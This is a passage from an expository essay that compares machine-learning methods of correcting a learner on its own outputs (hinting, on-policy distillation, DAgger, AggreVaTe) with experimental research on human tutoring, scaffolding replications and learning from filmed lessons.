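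### Measuring dependence on a hint

Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints. This 4-billion-parameter "hinter" reads the question, the correct solution and one of the learner's failed attempts, so its hints can address the learner's error. It writes four candidate hints, and the learner tries the question eight times with each.

A good hint has to let the learner succeed sometimes without doing the work for it. For a question about a quadratic equation, "try factoring the left-hand side" leaves the factoring to the learner, but a hint that states $x^2-5x+6=(x-2)(x-3)$ does it. Xia and colleagues measure the difference with *hint reliance*:

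$$\rho=\log\pi(\tau\mid q+h)-\log\pi(\tau\mid q)$$

Here τ is a correct solution that the learner wrote after seeing question q with hint h. The first term is the log probability of that solution with the hint, and the second is the log probability of the same solution without the hint. If ρ is near zero, the learner would have been almost as likely to write the solution unaided.

Averaging ρ over correct solutions gives a bound on the learner's success rate without the hint:

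$$p\ge p_h\,e^{-\rho}$$

where $p_h$ is its success rate with the hint. If half the hinted attempts succeed and reliance is 1, the learner must already have at least an 18% chance of succeeding alone. If reliance is 5, the bound guarantees only 0.3%. This describes the learner as it stands and doesn't prove that training on a low-reliance solution will improve it. A very effective hint on a question the learner can hardly ever solve must also have high reliance, so penalizing reliance partly penalizes effectiveness.

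The hinter's reward rises when the learner's eight attempts are likely to include both successes and failures, and falls as reliance per token increases. Without the reliance penalty, hints grew longer and included more of the algebra. On one geometry question, the learner succeeded about one time in eight with an 18-word hint to express the answer with a parameter and then eliminate it. The learner succeeded three times in eight with a 108-word hint from the version without the penalty, which set up the equations.

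The vaguer hints helped the models less when they were given, but the models learned more from them. The Llama model averaged 24.6% with the penalty and 23.7% without it, and the Qwen model averaged 44.2% and 42.7%. Since the two versions differ only in the hinter's reward, this is better evidence for partial help than the comparison with GRPO. However, it doesn't show that the hints were purely about strategy. In another of the paper's examples, a supposedly conceptual hint gives the length of a diagonal as "just above 25", and the correct answer is 25.

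Each training step with the hinter also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step, and GRPO didn't get extra training to make up for the difference.

Success may not rise steadily with more help, either. *KnowRL* (2026) reports that a model's success jumps when a hint includes certain key pieces of knowledge, instead of rising gradually with the hint's length. If so, a tutor who increases help level by level may succeed because one level happens to supply the missing piece.

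### What the teacher has to know about the learner

Graded hints and complete labels both require a teacher who can help from wherever the learner has ended up. Wood lists six challenges for human tutors:

- knowing the task
- relating that knowledge to what the learner is doing
- seeing the situation from the learner's point of view
- holding back
- saying little, and saying it clearly
- choosing the right moment

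Understanding a task isn't enough to teach it. In Wood's study of children counting coins, some of the helpers understood the task but couldn't help their partners. After more than 600 children had tried the pyramid, new children still surprised Wood. He thinks it takes so long to learn to teach a subject because a tutor has to learn many particular difficulties and how to respond to them. A tutor often understands a pupil's mistake only after the lesson.

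Timing is hard because both waiting and stepping in can do harm. Wood considers self-correction one of the best signs of learning, and a tutor who steps in too soon prevents it. But some pupils using his computer tutor made as many as 30 unsuccessful moves in a row, presumably guessing, and pupils who persisted like this tended to learn less. Wood can't say in advance how long a tutor should wait.

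In DAgger, an expert who labels a lap after the learner has finished it doesn't have to decide when to help, and an expert that is a program can easily be set not to intervene. But the expert still has to understand the learner's situation.

### When the teacher reads unfamiliar text

A language model acting as a teacher may give poor guidance on text it would never have written. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by having a 4-billion-parameter teacher finish solutions begun by a 0.6-billion-parameter student. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, and its accuracy fell quickly towards the student's.

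Students trained on the teacher's scores for only the first 30% of each solution's tokens learned about as much as students trained on the scores for all of them, while those trained on only the last 30% learned almost nothing.

Unreliable scores are one explanation. Another is that a solution's important decisions may come early, leaving even a perfect teacher little to add later. In Thinking Machines' ice-cube example, the teacher penalized the start of the wrong reasoning but not the answer that followed from it. A teacher that fails to rescue a bad solution may also still judge its next token correctly.

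The proposed remedy gives less weight to a token the more the teacher and student have already disagreed:

$$w_t=1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}$$

Here $A_k$ is the difference between their log probabilities for token k, and T is the length of the solution. The weight reaches 0.5 when half of the solution's total disagreement has occurred. It falls from 1 to 0 over every solution, even one that is correct throughout, so it measures a solution's quality only roughly.

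With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the weights raised the score on the AIME 2025 competition from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten training steps. By the end of training, the advantage had shrunk to 1.7 points. Averaged over five mathematics and programming tests, the weighted version did as well after ten steps as the ordinary version did at the end, so the weights mainly made training faster.

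Another option is to change the kind of help where the teacher's scores are suspect. Xing and colleagues choose the kind of help for each token based on the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the student learns from the ordinary score 20% of the time and from tokens to which the teacher gives higher probability the other 80%.

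In one experiment, ordinary on-policy distillation averaged 46.8% on three mathematics competitions. Ignoring very large penalties raised the average to 47.7%, and training the student on the teacher's preferred tokens in doubtful places raised it to 49.0%. When the student has gone badly wrong, naming a better action, as DAgger's expert does, apparently helps more than saying nothing or only criticizing. For another student, with 1.7 billion parameters, the complete method beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 3.3 points on mathematics and 6.2 points on science and engineering questions.

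### Going back to before the mistake

A tutor faced with a badly built pyramid can take off the top levels and start again from the last sound one. Wang and colleagues, whose *Backtracking When It Strays* measured how a student's predictions drift on its own text, found that a teacher's predictions drift there too. They call this reversed exposure bias, and their remedy resembles taking the pyramid apart:

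1. The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher rates each step by the average probability it gives to the step's tokens.
2. The program lets the student continue as long as the rating stays above a threshold. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is undecided, because several next steps may be reasonable.
3. When a step falls below the threshold, the program looks back for the sharpest drop in the ratings, since the mistake may have come earlier than its visible effect.
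4. The teacher continues from just before that drop.
5. The student trains on its own flawed attempt, followed by a word such as "However" and the teacher's continuation.

This method averaged 66.6% on mathematics tests with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The best alternative, in which the teacher immediately replaced steps to which it assigned too low a probability, scored 59.4%. With another teacher, the gap was only 2.5 points. When the teacher continued from the flawed text instead of going back, the student's success rate on single attempts at the AIME 2024 problems fell from 34.2% to 30.8%. Removing any other part of the method caused a smaller drop.

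The threshold also expresses Wood's timing problem as a number. A strict threshold interrupts the student constantly and discards acceptable steps, while a lenient one lets errors accumulate. The student did best with a moderate threshold, which the researchers found by trial and error. Their result gives no reason to think the same threshold would suit another student.

Wang and colleagues' method performed about as well as on-policy distillation in a comparison using smaller models. It needed less memory and time because the student trained on finished texts.

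### When the teacher sees too much

A teacher who knows the answer finds it especially hard to see the task from the learner's point of view. Programmers often give a machine teacher extra information so that it can correct a student. In *CV-OPD*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined Vision-OPD, in which a student answers questions about a picture and the teacher sees an enlarged view of the relevant part. The student can learn which answers the teacher favors without learning where to look.

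To test for this, they covered the relevant part of each picture. With black patches, the student answered 42.4% of the questions correctly before training and 43.5% after. With random noise, it answered 42.9% correctly before and 48.7% after. Training made the student slightly better at answering without the evidence, but the untrained model already did almost as well, so most of the trained student's success on these covered pictures had another cause.

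Their remedy adds a second teacher that is given an irrelevant part of the picture. Training moves the student's predictions towards the first teacher's and away from the second's. The student's average score on six visual tests with intact pictures rose from 75.9% to 78.2%.

This method also stops teaching when all eight of the student's attempts are wrong, because the teacher would have to give advice from the middle of a failed answer. Scaf-GRPO offers help in exactly that case, which it can do because the model starts a new attempt instead of continuing a failed one.

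### Counting errors by what they cost

An expert who always knows the right action can still teach badly if every error counts the same. DAgger trains the learner to agree with the expert as often as possible. Ross and Bagnell imagine a road beside a cliff, where a learner that drives straight over the edge disagrees with the expert only once. After that, the expert's only advice is to go straight on, which is easy to copy. DAgger could therefore prefer this learner to one that wobbles harmlessly along the road and disagrees with the expert many times.

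Their alternative is AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate. It measures what an action costs:

1. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment.
2. It tries an action, which may be a bad one.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the attempt, and the program records the total cost from that moment on, called the *cost-to-go*.
4. The program adds this result to the earlier data and trains a new policy to choose actions with a low expected cost-to-go.

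Suppose one learner makes ten small steering errors per lap, each costing 0.1, while another makes a single error costing 50. The second learner scores better under DAgger, which counts errors, but the first scores better under AggreVaTe, which adds up their costs (1 against 50).

The same change improves the guarantee. DAgger's bound multiplies the error rate by u, the cost of the worst possible mistake. AggreVaTe's bound uses the average cost of the mistakes the learner actually makes. Suppose a 100-step task has an error rate of 1%, and 98% of errors cost 0.1 while the rest cost 50. After enough training, DAgger's bound allows an extra cost of 50 per attempt, and AggreVaTe's allows 1.1.

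AggreVaTe's information is harder to collect, though. DAgger gets a label for every step of an attempt, but AggreVaTe may get only one cost from a whole attempt, and someone may have to drive towards the cliff to obtain it. Ross and Bagnell point out that the expert can estimate the cost instead, and that even a crude estimate may help.

Wood likewise distinguishes between errors. A child who tries a block in the wrong place may be finding out what can be done with the toy, so a tutor can let that error pass.

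AggreVaTe can still mislead a learner that cannot match the expert's skill. Suppose the learner can choose between a short road along a narrow ridge and a longer, safer road. The expert can drive the ridge, but no policy available to the learner can. Because the expert finishes every trial, trials on the ridge always go well, so the learner may choose it and eventually fall. A tutor makes the same mistake by steering a child towards a method that only the tutor can carry out. An older algorithm, SEARN, can avoid this by having the learner finish the attempt, but Ross and Bagnell note that this can be impractical in imitation learning, and that people who use SEARN usually let the expert finish instead.

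## Does fitting help to the learner's errors teach people more?

Wood and Middleton's study of mothers couldn't separate the effect of contingent teaching from differences between the children. In an experiment reported in 1978, David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton avoided this problem by deciding which kind of teaching each child got. Nienke Smit, who later led a replication of the experiment, explains in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that the result convinced everyone from policymakers to teacher trainers that scaffolding works.

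### Four ways to teach the pyramid

One tutor taught 32 preschool children to build the pyramid, using each of four methods with eight children. The children then tried to build it alone.

| Method | What the tutor did | Levels of help on Wood's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Showed the child how to build | 5 |
| Verbal | Only talked | 1 and 2 |
| Swing | Alternated between vague clues and demonstrations | 1 and 5 |
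| Contingent | Gave more help after a failure and less after a success | 1 to 5 |

The researchers had some reason to expect demonstration to fail. In the earlier study of mothers, three relied almost entirely on showing the child how to put everything together, and Wood and Middleton called the results "disastrous" (quoted in VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007, *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*).

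The children who received contingent teaching did far better than the others. Hendrick gives effect sizes of d = 3.25 to 5.69. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, and researchers commonly call 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, even d = 3.25 means a random child from the contingent group would outscore a random child from the other group about 99 times in 100. Hendrick considers effects of this size implausible.

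### The replication

For more than 45 years, nobody published a close replication of the experiment. In 2021 and 2022, Smit and colleagues ran one with 285 three-year-olds, using the same puzzle, instructions and four methods. They registered their hypotheses and analysis scripts beforehand, worked at 26 locations, and used several trained tutors instead of one. The people who coded the children's performance didn't know which method each child had received.

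The lessons took about as long as the original ones. The tutors followed the prescribed method 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in 1978, according to the same researchers. Both experiments therefore tested a diluted form of the method, and the two were diluted about equally.

Children taught contingently did not achieve more alone, work more efficiently or manage more independently than children taught by other methods. According to Hendrick, the Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, strongly favored no effect. With about 71 children per method, the estimated difference between two methods should fall within a third of a standard deviation of the true difference 95% of the time. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit, but not one about as large as the benefit reported in 1978.

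The tie between the four methods could mean that all of them worked or that none of them did much, and the experiment had no untaught group to show which. The second possibility is harder to dismiss because in the 1976 study, three-year-olds succeeded more than twice as often after the tutor showed them what to do as after she told them. Children who received only verbal instruction should therefore have learned less than children who saw demonstrations, yet in the replication they did just as well. Success during a lesson may be a poor guide to what a child retains, and the final test may also not have been very sensitive to differences in teaching.

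### Why the two results differ

Hendrick mainly attributes the effect to chance in a tiny sample. Effects reported in small studies do tend to be exaggerated, because a small study usually gets noticed only if it shows a large difference. But chance alone is unlikely to produce an effect this large. If two methods were equally good and each were tested on eight children, d would reach 3.25 in fewer than one in ten thousand experiments, assuming normally distributed scores.

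Three of the four groups performed nearly the same in 1978 and in the 2022 replication. Only the original contingent group stood out, and its eight children had tried to join blocks far more often than the children in the replication. Hendrick suggests that they may have happened to be more motivated or more confident. The calculation above already allows for the chance that random assignment put the keenest children in one group, so a systematic cause seems more likely. A single tutor taught all 32 children and knew which method she was using, so she may have been more encouraging when she taught contingently, but this is a guess that nobody can check now.

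It is also possible that the contingent teaching itself made the original children more active, since a tutor who holds back leaves more room for attempts. If so, tutors in the replication followed the rule equally often but didn't reproduce whatever made the children more active.

When Smit wrote to Wood about the results, Wood replied that the "ecology of infants" had changed a lot, though he thought preschoolers should still be able to learn the task. Hendrick objects that unless Wood says what has changed, this reply protects the theory from any evidence. Wood's explanation also fits poorly with the scores of the other three groups, which should have shifted too if children now differ in ways that affect building a pyramid. He would have to argue that only children's response to contingent teaching has changed.

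Smit's own hypothesis is that the children's age and attention affected the result. In the replication, the older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones, many children lost concentration, and their command of language varied widely. A tutor can hardly fit help to a child who isn't looking at the same blocks. This explanation is plausible for three-year-olds, and it would limit the result to them. It doesn't explain why the method worked so well in 1978, unless those children were older or more attentive. Smit is now pursuing the idea in a project described in Utrecht University's *Dr. Nienke Smit*, which includes a test of whether pupils learn more from teachers who have practiced getting a pupil to focus on the same thing they do.

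The scale of help may also be flawed, because it treats a physical demonstration as more help than any amount of talk. Hendrick compares a tutor who dictates every step with one who gently gestures towards the right blocks. The first arguably takes over more, but scores lower. If the levels are in the wrong order, a tutor who moves up a level may be giving less help.

It was also hard to know when to help, because the rule required an immediate response to each success or failure and it isn't obvious when a child has failed. Some children in the replication sat quietly and didn't start, while others rushed through one attempt after another. Some who had just received help immediately asked for more, because they wanted to finish quickly while the tutor wanted them to manage alone. Smit and colleagues cite Wood's own doubts about when to step in.

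Smit told Utrecht University that scaffolding works less well than people believed, though she doesn't conclude that it is useless. She said it depends on timing and fine-tuning that a simple procedure leaves out. In an exchange with Hendrick, she advised teachers to tolerate watching a child struggle, keep paying attention, and work towards "leading by following". Wood used the same phrase in his keynote for keeping a goal in mind while staying open to what the child does. A subtler kind of contingent teaching may well work, but the replication tested the one version that was precise enough to test. Until somebody specifies another, the claim that real scaffolding is more sophisticated has no experimental support.

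### What the pyramid experiment can tell us about on-policy correction

The replication looks at first like evidence against responding to a learner's own mistakes. It is mostly evidence about how much help to give.

In the verbal condition the tutor only talked, so anything built by the time she spoke was the child's own work. In the swing condition a vague clue left the child to do something, and the tutor gave her next instruction in the situation that resulted. Both methods therefore gave help in situations that the child's actions had produced, as contingent teaching did. They differed from contingent teaching in how much help the tutor gave, since the verbal tutor could only talk and the swing tutor switched between the least and the most help on the scale.

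Only the demonstration condition comes close to a recording. VanLehn and colleagues describe it as the least interactive of the four, with the tutor just showing the procedure. It differs from contingent teaching both in whose situations the child learns from and in how much help the child gets, so the 1978 result could not have shown that children need correction of their own errors, even if it had held up. The tie is more informative, because it means that neither difference mattered much to these children, unless one helped and the other did harm. This is modest evidence for demonstrations, at least live ones, with one toy and one age group.

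These findings don't apply directly to DAgger, which has no levels of help. They are more relevant to Scaf-GRPO's graded hints, whose benefit also failed to replicate when another team tested them.

### Other tests of contingent help

FORRT's replication catalog lists only Smit's attempt to replicate *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*. The Dutch team's project description lists two looser tests, by Pratt and Savoy-Levine in 1998 and by Murphy and Messer in 2000. Both used older children, other subjects and other comparison groups. Their results favored contingent help, but Utrecht University describes the estimates as very imprecise. Pratt and Savoy-Levine compared tutors who used the full range of help with tutors who used part of it or only the most controlling levels, so their study, too, was about the amount of help.

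In a third study, reported by VanLehn and colleagues, Swanson (1992) taught college students how lenses work, either by Wood's contingent method or by lecturing. The students who received contingent tutoring learned more. However, lecturing differs from contingent tutoring in more than one way, as demonstration did in the pyramid study, and the same person delivered both the lectures and the tutoring.

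Wood was more confident about the wider literature. In his keynote he mentioned about 20 studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring, which he thought gave "pretty good" confirmation. Smit's team considers the evidence scarce and weak. Much of the disagreement is about which kinds of study count as evidence, because most of this research is correlational and has the same weakness as the study of mothers.

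Unlike a private tutor, a classroom teacher who spends longer with one group leaves the others alone. In an experiment at 20 Dutch schools, 30 teachers taught five lessons on the European Union to 768 pupils aged 12 to 15, who worked in small groups. Seventeen of the teachers learned to find out what pupils understood before helping them. The share of their responses that followed the shift rule rose from about 50% to about 80%, while the other teachers stayed between 30% and 40%. The time each group worked between visits also rose, from about five minutes to ten.

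More contingent help didn't lead to better results on either of two tests of knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for how hard pupils said they had worked, more contingent help went with more learning on one test where teachers came round rarely, but with less learning where they came round often. This may mean that well-fitted help matters most when it has to last a long time. The pattern may also be due to chance, since it appeared only after the adjustment and not on the other test. The researchers also judged each teacher from just four conversations. Pupils appreciated contingent help more, however often it came.

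### Tutors who stopped explaining

Tutoring can work well without a tutor who fits help precisely to errors. *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) reviews earlier research in which the average tutored student scored between 0.4 and 2.3 standard deviations above the average student in an ordinary class. Yet most tutors have little training, and those with more don't get significantly better results.

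Transcripts show why training may matter so little. Two professional physics tutors used as many as eight different tactics to teach a single rule. They explained some student errors and not others, with no visible system, and students who heard explanations didn't learn more. A closer analysis of one student's sessions found that the student showed confusion six times on one problem and the tutor ignored it five times. The student corrected only two of seven misconceptions.

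In these transcripts, students were more likely to learn a rule if they made an error and recognized it as one. That fits Wood's view that learners can tell from an error what to attend to, but the tutor need not be the one who points out the error.

Chi and colleagues then tested how much the tutor's explanations contribute. Students read a text about the human heart with a tutor. In the first study, the tutors taught as usual and did most of the talking. For the second, the researchers trained the tutors to stop explaining and giving feedback, and instead to prompt the student with questions that contained no information about the heart. The students did most of the talking in this study, and they learned just as much as in the first.

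The students had longer and deeper exchanges with the tutor and read more of the text, and this seems to have made up for the missing explanations, although weaker readers got less out of the text. Because the text was always there, the experiment shows that the tutor needn't be the one to supply correct information, not that students can do without it. The comparison also wasn't perfectly even, because the tutors had had practice by the time they taught the second group.

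For a procedural skill, feedback on errors appears to help. Chi and colleagues cite experiments by John Anderson's group with a computer tutor for the programming language Lisp. Students who got feedback on their errors generally scored higher afterwards than students who got none. Immediate feedback halved the time they needed to reach the required standard, but didn't necessarily improve their scores more than later feedback did. These students all worked on their own programs, so the result supports correcting a learner's own errors. It gives less support to the idea that the correction must come at a particular moment.

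### A tutor against a text with the same content

If tutored students learn more than readers, the tutor may just have told them more. VanLehn and colleagues therefore ran seven experiments in which tutors and texts covered the same physics. They were testing what they call the *interaction hypothesis*, that students learn more from one-to-one dialogue than from less interactive instruction with the same content.

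One question asked about a head-on collision between a light car and a massive truck. Which vehicle suffers the greater force, and which undergoes the greater change in motion? Many students believe that the truck exerts more force. In fact the forces are equal, and the car's motion changes more because it has less mass. Students began by typing an explanation. After that, the conditions differed:

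- A physics instructor discussed the explanation with the student by typed messages, trying to draw out the right ideas instead of lecturing.
- One of two computer tutors, Why2-Atlas or Why2-AutoTutor, held a similar dialogue. If a student thought that the car exerted no force on the truck, Why2-Atlas asked whether the car could dent it.
- A program showed a series of short lessons covering every flaw the researchers expected in answers to that question. The student then revised the explanation.

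Every student finished by studying a model answer. The short lessons were the same whatever the student had written. The researchers made them by turning Why2-Atlas's dialogues into plain text.

In the first experiment, 86 students who had studied college physics completed ten such problems. These are their scores on a multiple-choice test, with the final column adjusted for differences in the scores before training:

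| Teaching | Minutes spent working | Before (%) | After (%) | After, adjusted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human tutor | 120 | 59.6 | 73.6 | 76.7 |
| Why2-Atlas | 160 | 70.2 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
| Why2-AutoTutor | 183 | 65.0 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Short lessons | 61 | 64.0 | 78.5 | 79.1 |

The differences between the adjusted scores were no larger than chance would produce. The essay tests gave the same result however they were marked. The students with the short lessons had the highest adjusted score each time, and they had worked for about half as long as those with a human tutor and a third as long as those with a computer. The typed conversations put the human tutors at some disadvantage, because students spent more than half of their time waiting for replies. Although the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a large difference, of about one standard deviation, the scores gave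 no sign of an advantage for the tutors.

The second experiment removed the students' own attempts from the reading condition. Sixteen students read passages from a physics textbook on the same principles, 32 used Why2-AutoTutor, and 19 received no teaching. The students who used the tutor learned more than the readers, who did no better than those who received no teaching.

So students learned as much from a text as from a tutor when they first wrote an answer and later revised it, but they learned nothing measurable when they only read. The texts may explain some of that gap, because the short lessons repeated their points and addressed particular misconceptions, while the passages came from an ordinary textbook. But the earlier research that VanLehn and colleagues review shows the same contrast. Tutoring usually worked better than reading, lectures and demonstrations, and about as well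 as methods in which students also answered questions or solved problems.

Evens and Michael did two studies of teaching how medical events affect the heart and circulation. In the first, students learned more from expert tutors than from a textbook the tutors had written to cover what they normally taught. The second compared two computer programs that both had students make predictions and told them whether they were right. One program then discussed the error and the other printed an explanation, but students learned as much from either.

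VanLehn and colleagues counted the 1978 pyramid experiment among the cases where tutoring beat a passive method. In the replication, demonstration did as well as tutoring, so the experiment no longer belongs on that list. Losing it weakens the pattern a little but doesn't overturn it.

### Why a standard text can correct a particular mistake

In imitation learning terms, the short lessons are a hybrid. They were off-policy as training material, because the researchers wrote them before any student answered and didn't adapt them to the answers. But each student came to them having just made a mistake of their own. A student who had just written that the truck exerts more force could find the lesson on equal forces and apply it to that sentence.

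This works for two reasons. First, the researchers had studied 120 students' written solutions, so they knew what tended to go wrong, and they expected only about five misconceptions per problem on average, few enough for a text to cover. A text couldn't cover every half-built pyramid or every wrong turn in a 3,000-token calculation. Second, people can search a text for the part that concerns them, which a program that learns by behavior cloning doesn't do.

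Tutors and short lessons produced equal results, but this doesn't show that recordings alone are enough for people, because these readers had also made and revised their own attempts. It also doesn't support the strong claim that somebody has to diagnose and answer each error individually, since the learners could do part of the diagnosis themselves.

### Students who weren't ready for the text

The results changed when VanLehn and colleagues tested students who had never taken college physics. These novices used the original materials in the fourth experiment, somewhat simpler ones in the fifth, and much simpler ones in the last two. Novices learned considerably more with a tutor than with a text when the content was meant for students who had taken a physics course, but the advantage was no longer reliable when the content suited novices.

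That is roughly what Wood would expect of struggling learners. The reason may be that a tutor can fill gaps in their knowledge as they come up. VanLehn and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how the heart makes its sound but doesn't know what a chamber is. This student is lost at once if the explanation begins with the heart's four chambers, but in a conversation the student can ask what a chamber is, and the tutor can explain before going on. A reader of the same explanation may not be able to tell which of several unfamiliar words matters.

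A text written for novices fills many of those gaps in advance, which may be why it removed most of the need for a tutor. But someone still has to find out that the reader is a novice and choose the easier text. Wood calls this domain contingency. The pyramid experiments didn't test it because every child had the same 21 blocks.

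## Do people learn as much from watching another learner's lesson?

VanLehn and colleagues gave their students short physics lessons that covered mistakes the researchers expected. A film of a real lesson is a corrected-error transcript for later viewers, showing mistakes a student actually made and the tutor's responses. If viewers learn as much as the filmed student did, it may not matter much whose errors a lesson corrects.

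Early studies had conflicting results on how well vicarious learning works. Chi and Roy (2006), in *Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively*, suspected the results differed because some observers did more than others while watching. In a pilot study, people overheard someone else's lesson on assembling a radio kit and explained it to themselves as they listened. They did as well as the people who had the lesson.

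### A filmed lesson and a partner

*Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively* (Chi, Roy and Hausmann, 2008) compared five ways of learning to solve physics problems. An instructor with 30 years' experience tutored ten students individually on three mechanics problems, and the researchers filmed each session. Ten pairs of students each watched one of the films while trying to solve the same problems. Another ten pairs worked on the problems with a text. The remaining students worked alone, with either a film or the text.

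The pairs who watched a film learned to solve the problems as well as the students who had the tutor. Chi and Roy's early report of what appears to be the same experiment gives scores on a test of deeper understanding, adjusted for what the students knew beforehand. The tutored students scored 62.1%, and the others scored as follows:

| Material | In pairs (%) | Alone (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film of a tutoring session | 59.5 | 43.5 |
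| Text | 50.9 | 41.1 |

The tutored students and the pairs with a film did significantly better than the other three groups, but did not differ significantly from each other. With only ten tutored students and ten pairs, though, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or larger, so it could have missed a moderate advantage from being tutored.

Working with a partner raised the score by 16 points for students who watched a film and by 10 for students who read the text. Watching a film instead of reading the text raised it by almost 9 points for pairs, but by only 2 for students working alone.

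Solo viewers who often paused or rewound the tape, or worked on the blackboard, scored 54.2%, while the less active ones scored 37.7%. Chi and Roy take this as support for their idea that observers learn when they are active. But the students weren't randomly assigned to be active, and those who already found the physics easier to follow may have had more to write down.

The researchers also looked at which parts of a session correlated with learning. The tutored students learned mainly from their own efforts to work things out, and the pairs learned from hearing a coherent exchange between tutor and student. Chi, Roy and Hausmann conclude that tutoring works when the student builds an understanding, alone or with the tutor, and not when the tutor simply conveys information. This agrees with Chi and colleagues' 2001 experiment, in which students learned just as much when their tutors stopped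 explaining.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014), in *Comparing Learning from Observing and from Human Tutoring*, tried the method with a different subject. Their first study used lessons on diffusion, which spreads a drop of dye through water. Students find diffusion hard because the dye visibly flows in one direction while its molecules move at random. Five tutors, four of them inexperienced, each taught two college students and also recorded lectures on the same material. Ten pairs of students watched the tutoring films and ten other pairs watched the lectures. All the pairs filled in the same workbook as the tutored students.

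In *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017), the tutored students and the pairs who watched tutoring both improved by about one standard deviation on the 11 test questions that applied the ideas to new situations, with no significant difference between them. The pairs who watched a lecture improved by about a third of a standard deviation, which could have been chance. So the original finding held up with less experienced tutors and a different kind of material.

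The second study used younger students and didn't replicate the first one's result, so the evidence that watching can match tutoring comes from college students. Younger students may be less able to keep a useful discussion going without a teacher, but that is only a guess.

An earlier study in a school, Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues (2011), in *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone*, tested the parts of the method separately. It involved 65 eighth-graders, who watched either a lesson on diffusion or a lecture by the same tutor, alone or in pairs. The researchers measured gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

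$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{100-\text{score before}}$$

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a pupil made, so going from 20% to 60% and going from 80% to 90% are both gains of 50%. Pupils who watched in pairs gained 21% on average and those who watched alone gained 5.5%, so the benefit of a partner extends to younger students. The kind of film made no significant difference overall. On questions that the materials had answered explicitly, pupils who saw the tutoring film gained 39% and those who saw the lecture gained 24%. On the other questions, most of which required pupils to apply the ideas in a new context, hardly anyone gained anything.

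The two diffusion experiments therefore both favor tutoring films over lectures, but on different kinds of questions. Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian set aside the 18 test questions that resembled the workbook because their theory is about deeper learning. In the school experiment, the advantage appeared only on the more direct questions. The harder ones may have been too hard for eighth-graders, but each finding is still based on only part of a test.

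In *Learning from Problem Solving while Observing Worked Examples*, Craig, Gadgil and colleagues tested the method with 64 students in a physics course at the US Naval Academy. Some pairs watched an expert tutoring a student, other pairs watched the expert solving the same problems aloud, and a third group watched the expert's solutions individually. The three groups did equally well immediately afterwards. On later homework, the pairs who had watched tutoring did better than both other groups, whether or not the problems were similar to the training problems.

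This is the best evidence that the benefit can last beyond the day of the experiment. But neither this study nor the school study included students with a human tutor, so neither tested whether watching is as good as being tutored. The Naval Academy students also did their problems in Andes, a computer tutoring system, so the film wasn't their only source of help.

### Why a student's mistakes might help viewers

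A lecture is closer to a demonstration, because the expert goes through the material correctly without a learner. It can also cover more ideas. In the college study, the tutors explained an average of 14.5 of 20 relevant ideas when lecturing and 10.9 when tutoring, since they had to spend time on whatever their student found difficult. The students in the tutoring films brought up another 3.6 ideas themselves, which made the totals equal.

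One explanation for the advantage of tutoring films is that viewers hear a common misconception and then hear the tutor correct it. In the school film, the tutor asked what makes molecules move to the other side of a container, and the pupil answered "pressure", the only misconception she stated outright. On a test question about why dye spreads, viewers of this film gained almost twice as much as viewers of the lecture. The researchers picked out this question after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence. The lecturer also mentioned misconceptions, but Muldner and colleagues suggest viewers may find a mistake easier to relate to when another learner makes it.

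Chi and colleagues doubt that the correction itself is what helps. In the college study, viewers didn't learn significantly more from films with more student errors or more tutor feedback. But this comparison included only ten pairs, too few to rule out that the correction is what helps. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, and with ten pairs a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

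Their own explanation is that seeing a student struggle makes viewers try harder. While watching, the pairs behaved quite differently depending on the film:

| What the viewers did | Lecture | Tutoring film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant comments per person | 28.2 | 45.4 |
| Workbook questions solved rather than copied, out of 22 | 10.9 | 16.7 |
| Questions that both partners helped to solve | 5.3 | 10.5 |
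| References to what the tutor said, per pair | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| References to what the student in the film said, per pair | None possible | 8.7 |

Viewers of the tutoring films talked about the student twice as often as about the tutor, although the student was more likely to be wrong. Chi and colleagues suggest that beginners can follow another beginner's thinking more easily than an expert's. Viewers also asked more questions when the student in their film asked more, so they may have been imitating a good learner.

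The student's errors seem to have prompted some of this discussion. The films contained an error in 27 of 70 problems, and the tutor responded in every case. Pairs made 8.4 relevant comments on these problems and 5.3 on the others. Difficult problems may lead to both more errors and more discussion, so it is better to compare the comments just before an error (2.9) with those just after it (3.7). The increase is small, but it is harder to attribute to the difficulty of the problem.

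Across all pairs, those who made more relevant comments also learned more (a correlation of 0.50). Solving more questions instead of copying the answers had no clear relation to learning. The evidence that effort explains the advantage is therefore mixed. The two explanations are also compatible, because a viewer who hears a mistake may start thinking about it and then learn from the tutor's correction.

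### What the observers did besides watching

In the 2008 and 2014 experiments, the pairs attempted the same problems as the student in the film, so they could make mistakes of their own. In one example from Chi and colleagues, a viewer repeated an idea from the video, that molecules move to where there is more room. Her partner corrected her, saying that molecules aren't trying to find room and simply have to move. They rewound the video and agreed that molecules have no particular destination.

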